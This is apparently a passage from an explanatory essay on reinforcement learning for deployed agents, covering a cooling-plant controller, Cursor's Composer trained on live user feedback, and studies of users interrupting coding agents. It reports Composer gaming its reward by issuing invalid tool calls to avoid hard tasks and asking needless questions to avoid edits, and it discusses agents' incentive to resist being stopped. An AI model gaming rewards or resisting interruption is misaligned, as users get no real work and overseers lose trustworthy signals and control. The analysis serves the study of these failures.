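*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested at two real sites. Every five minutes, the agent chose settings for the machines that chill a site's water, and its reward was the negative of the energy used. The team had no accurate simulator, so they relied on data from real operation, which produced only about 300 steps a day, and they retrained the agent daily.

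The plant's ordinary controller, a set of fixed rules, ran the plant until an operator flipped a switch to let the agent act. Control returned to the rules automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than the permitted margin or could find no permitted action. The researchers and Trane could also switch the agent off whenever they were uncomfortable with its choices. After such a stop, the agent could resume only when Trane flipped the switch again.

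Each new controller started with the water temperatures the old one had left, so a handover did not reset the plant. Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers by alternating them daily and ignoring the first two hours after each handover. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that this evidence comes from two field experiments, not from a lasting rollout.

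Training used a much shorter window. The agent learned to predict energy use over only the next 15 minutes, or three steps. Luo and colleagues preferred a fixed window partly because facility managers find it easier to understand than discounting. But a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so the team left the number of running chillers to separate rules.

They also trained only on data from periods when the agent was in control, because the fixed rules repeated the same few actions. This data still included the mistakes the agent made before the rules took over.

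### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and has since renamed the product Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Composer, Cursor's own language model for coding, can read and edit files and run commands.

Composer's main training takes place in simulated coding environments. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that software can save, copy and restore these environments and controls their internet access. The environments therefore provide ordinary episodes with resets. But a user, who may give vague instructions and object to the result, is much harder to simulate than a computer.

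In 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described an additional stage of training on real users. It runs in a loop:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training software adjusts the model's weights.
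4. The new version takes a set of tests, in case it has become worse in some unexpected way.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users and the loop starts again.

Each round takes about five hours, so the data come from nearly the same version of the model that Cursor is training, and the training stays almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say that rewards from users are noisy even with fresh data, and that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

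They tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving users different versions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues do not say how many users took part, how long an edit had to survive, or whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. For scale, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which 44% of agent-written code survived into the developers' final saved versions. From 44%, a gain of 2.28% would bring the figure to about 45% if it is relative, or 46% if it is in percentage points. This gain is modest, but Cursor can repeat the process several times a day.

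Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit causes a fault a month later, the model has already learned from the original reward. Cursor has since moved to Composer 2.5, and its *Composer* page still features the real-time method.

### Invalid commands as a free exit

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, a short structured message that other software carries out. If the message is invalid, nothing runs. Cursor originally left examples with invalid tool calls out of the training data. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for those calls.

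Jackson and colleagues do not publish their reward values, so suppose that a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. Suppose also that half the tasks are easy for the model and half are hard.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 20% |
| Expected reward for trying | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Invalid call, example dropped | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid call, counted as a failure | −1 | −1 |

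In the simplest form of this training, each update makes an action more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative. A dropped example produces no update, so it has the same effect as a reward of 0. On hard tasks, honest attempts earn −0.6 on average, so the updates make them less likely. The probabilities of all the model's possible outputs must add up to 1, so invalid calls become more likely, even though they never earn a positive reward.

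The problem would also not show up in the data. A model that tries every task completes 55% of them. A model that makes an invalid call on every hard task completes only 45%, but those tasks disappear from the data, so the success rate recorded there rises from 55% to 90%.

The exit can be even more attractive if the training method first subtracts the average reward of recent examples from each reward, as many methods do. A dropped example then counts as average. Suppose easy, medium and hard tasks are equally common, with expected rewards of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.6. The average is 0.13, so only the hard tasks are worth avoiding. Once the model avoids them, the average of the remaining examples rises to 0.5, and the medium tasks become worth avoiding too.

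Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples. An invalid call now gets a reward of −1, which is worse than trying any task that has some chance of success. El Mhamdi and colleagues could safely delete interrupted steps because the deletions did not depend on where those steps led, whereas Composer's own output determined which examples Cursor had deleted.

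A zero-reward exit can be useful if the designer chooses it deliberately. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe the training of Tab, a Cursor model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

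$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model should therefore make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. After training with a more elaborate version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. Tab users often want no suggestion, but a Composer user who has asked for a bug fix gets nothing from an invalid command.

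Simulated training can also let a model end an attempt without penalty. Attempts have a maximum length, and some researchers drop any that exceed it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites one study in which this made the model's outputs lengthen too quickly. In small tests, Cursor saw no benefit from dropping overlong attempts, so it keeps them.

The report also describes a case where Cursor made training examples longer. When Composer 2 runs out of room during a long task, it writes a summary of its progress and continues from there. Training applies the final reward to the whole chain, including the summaries. If a summary omits something important and the task later fails as a result, the low reward therefore applies to that summary too. It would not if each example ended with a summary.

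### Asking questions to avoid edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues say a quirk in the reward function kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing, and that without a correction the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

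They do not explain the quirk. One possible explanation is that the reward function treated every question as an average result, which would cause the same spiral as in the example with three kinds of task.

The value of a question depends on what happens after it. Suppose an ambiguous request has a 40% chance of success if the model edits immediately and 80% if it asks first, and that 0.1 is deducted for the user's effort in answering. With the same rewards as before, editing immediately is worth −0.2 and asking is worth 0.5. For a clear request with a 90% chance of success either way, editing is worth 0.8 and asking 0.7. Scoring the rest of the conversation therefore favors asking only about the ambiguous request, whereas ending the example at the question gives useful and useless questions the same reward.

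Like the simulated Hopper's dive for a reset, both of Composer's tricks exploited a boundary that the designers had drawn. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real-time training than in simulation, because real users are trying to get work done, and that each trick therefore amounts to a bug report. They found and fixed these two, but the training reward could not have revealed either, since both tricks kept it from falling. Cursor noticed the questions because it was also tracking how often Composer made edits. A trick that affects nothing the company tracks could last much longer. For example, users might send fewer dissatisfied follow-ups because the code has improved or because its faults have become harder to notice.

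### How often users stop coding agents

Anthropic studied interruptions in Claude Code, its coding agent. It defined a turn as running from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People who had used Claude Code for about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. If interruptions were independent, a 20-turn session would have a 64% chance of at least one interruption at the lower rate and an 85% chance at the higher rate.

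Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. Newer users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run step in when something goes wrong. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026.

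*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real sessions with coding agents, found similar rates. Users interrupted Claude Code in between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns and pushed back against its response after roughly 46% of prompts. They therefore corrected finished responses about ten times as often as they stopped the agent partway.

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common were:

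| Reason for the interruption | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers, whose main reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than asked (51%).

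These reasons make an interruption hard to convert into a reward. In at least 19% of Anthropic's cases (the last three rows of the table), the user stopped the agent for a reason other than a mistake. As with Telrandhe and Sharma's robot arm, a fixed penalty for every interruption would punish the agent for these stops too. The user's next message is usually better evidence, because it may explain what was wrong or give a new instruction.

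Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* found a much lower share of stops by the agent. Anthropic treats such stops as an important form of oversight but acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary. An agent can also ask often because of a flaw in its reward, as Composer did.

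### Stopping, redirecting and resuming

When a user interrupts a coding agent, the agent usually resumes a moment later with new instructions. The files stay as the agent left them, and the conversation now includes the user's correction. If the agent was renaming a function in 40 files and had reached the fifteenth, the program may no longer run. A test the agent started may still be running, and another agent it asked for help may still be editing.

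In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) address this problem for large networks of AI agents. They propose that the system keep track of every process an agent has started or delegated, so that authorised overseers can stop all of them. They also want every means of interruption to come with a safe procedure for resuming, in case an analysis finds that the stop was unwarranted. If unusual activity triggers an automatic halt, full operation should resume only after someone has identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

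Tomašev and colleagues do not specify the procedure for resuming. A coding agent also needs one after a justified stop, because a user who corrects it normally wants the work to continue. It would at least need a record of the steps it had completed, and it would have to check whether the user had changed any files during the pause. If it had been sending a payment, it should find out whether the payment went through before trying again.

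Cursor's simulated environments can save both files and memory, but a real project can't always be returned to an earlier state. Restoring its files doesn't unsend an email, for example, so the agent has to continue from the current situation. The Cursor Research Team tests how well Composer 2 copes with interruptions and feedback partway through a task.

A good procedure for resuming also weakens any incentive to resist a stop, because it keeps the agent from losing much by resuming in a worse state, as the warehouse robot did. It also makes stopping the agent less risky for the user, who may otherwise let a doubtful action finish for fear of leaving the project half-changed.

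### Running for longer and learning in use

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say that most developers of language models release new versions only every few months. The weights stay fixed between releases, so an agent can work for hours without learning anything that lasts. If a user interrupts the agent and tells it to leave the database alone, that instruction becomes part of the conversation and affects what the agent does next. A new session starts without the instruction unless the agent or the user has saved a note.

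A user's reaction can also change Composer's weights, and every user may receive the new version about five hours later. If Cursor penalised interruptions, Composer could gradually learn to avoid them. An agent with fixed weights cannot learn this from its current users, although it might have learned it in earlier training.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents should learn from streams of experience that last for years. They say that language models have mostly worked in short episodes, carried little or no information from one to the next, and aimed only at results within the current episode. They want agents that can pursue distant goals and accept short-term losses to reach them. For example, a health agent could follow a person's sleep, activity and diet for months and adjust its advice as it learned what worked. They count both changes to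 a model's weights and adaptation within its working context as learning, so a model with fixed weights and a long memory could meet part of their description.

Composer's weights keep changing, but it learns from many users' short interactions instead of one long stream. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Feedback would then be less frequent but more informative, because the user would be judging a finished result.

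Longer examples would close some of the loopholes that Composer found. If the reward covered the whole job, an invalid command or a needless question would only delay the result. Silver and Sutton also suggest basing rewards on measurable outcomes, such as a health agent's effect on resting heart rate, and using feedback from users to adjust which outcomes count. That feedback could correct a badly chosen reward, as long as users notice the problem.

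But as in the warehouse, an agent has a stronger reason to prevent a stop when its reward counts more of the future. An agent that earns 1 point per day and is paused for a week loses at most 1 point within any one-day training example, but 7 points if its reward covers six months.
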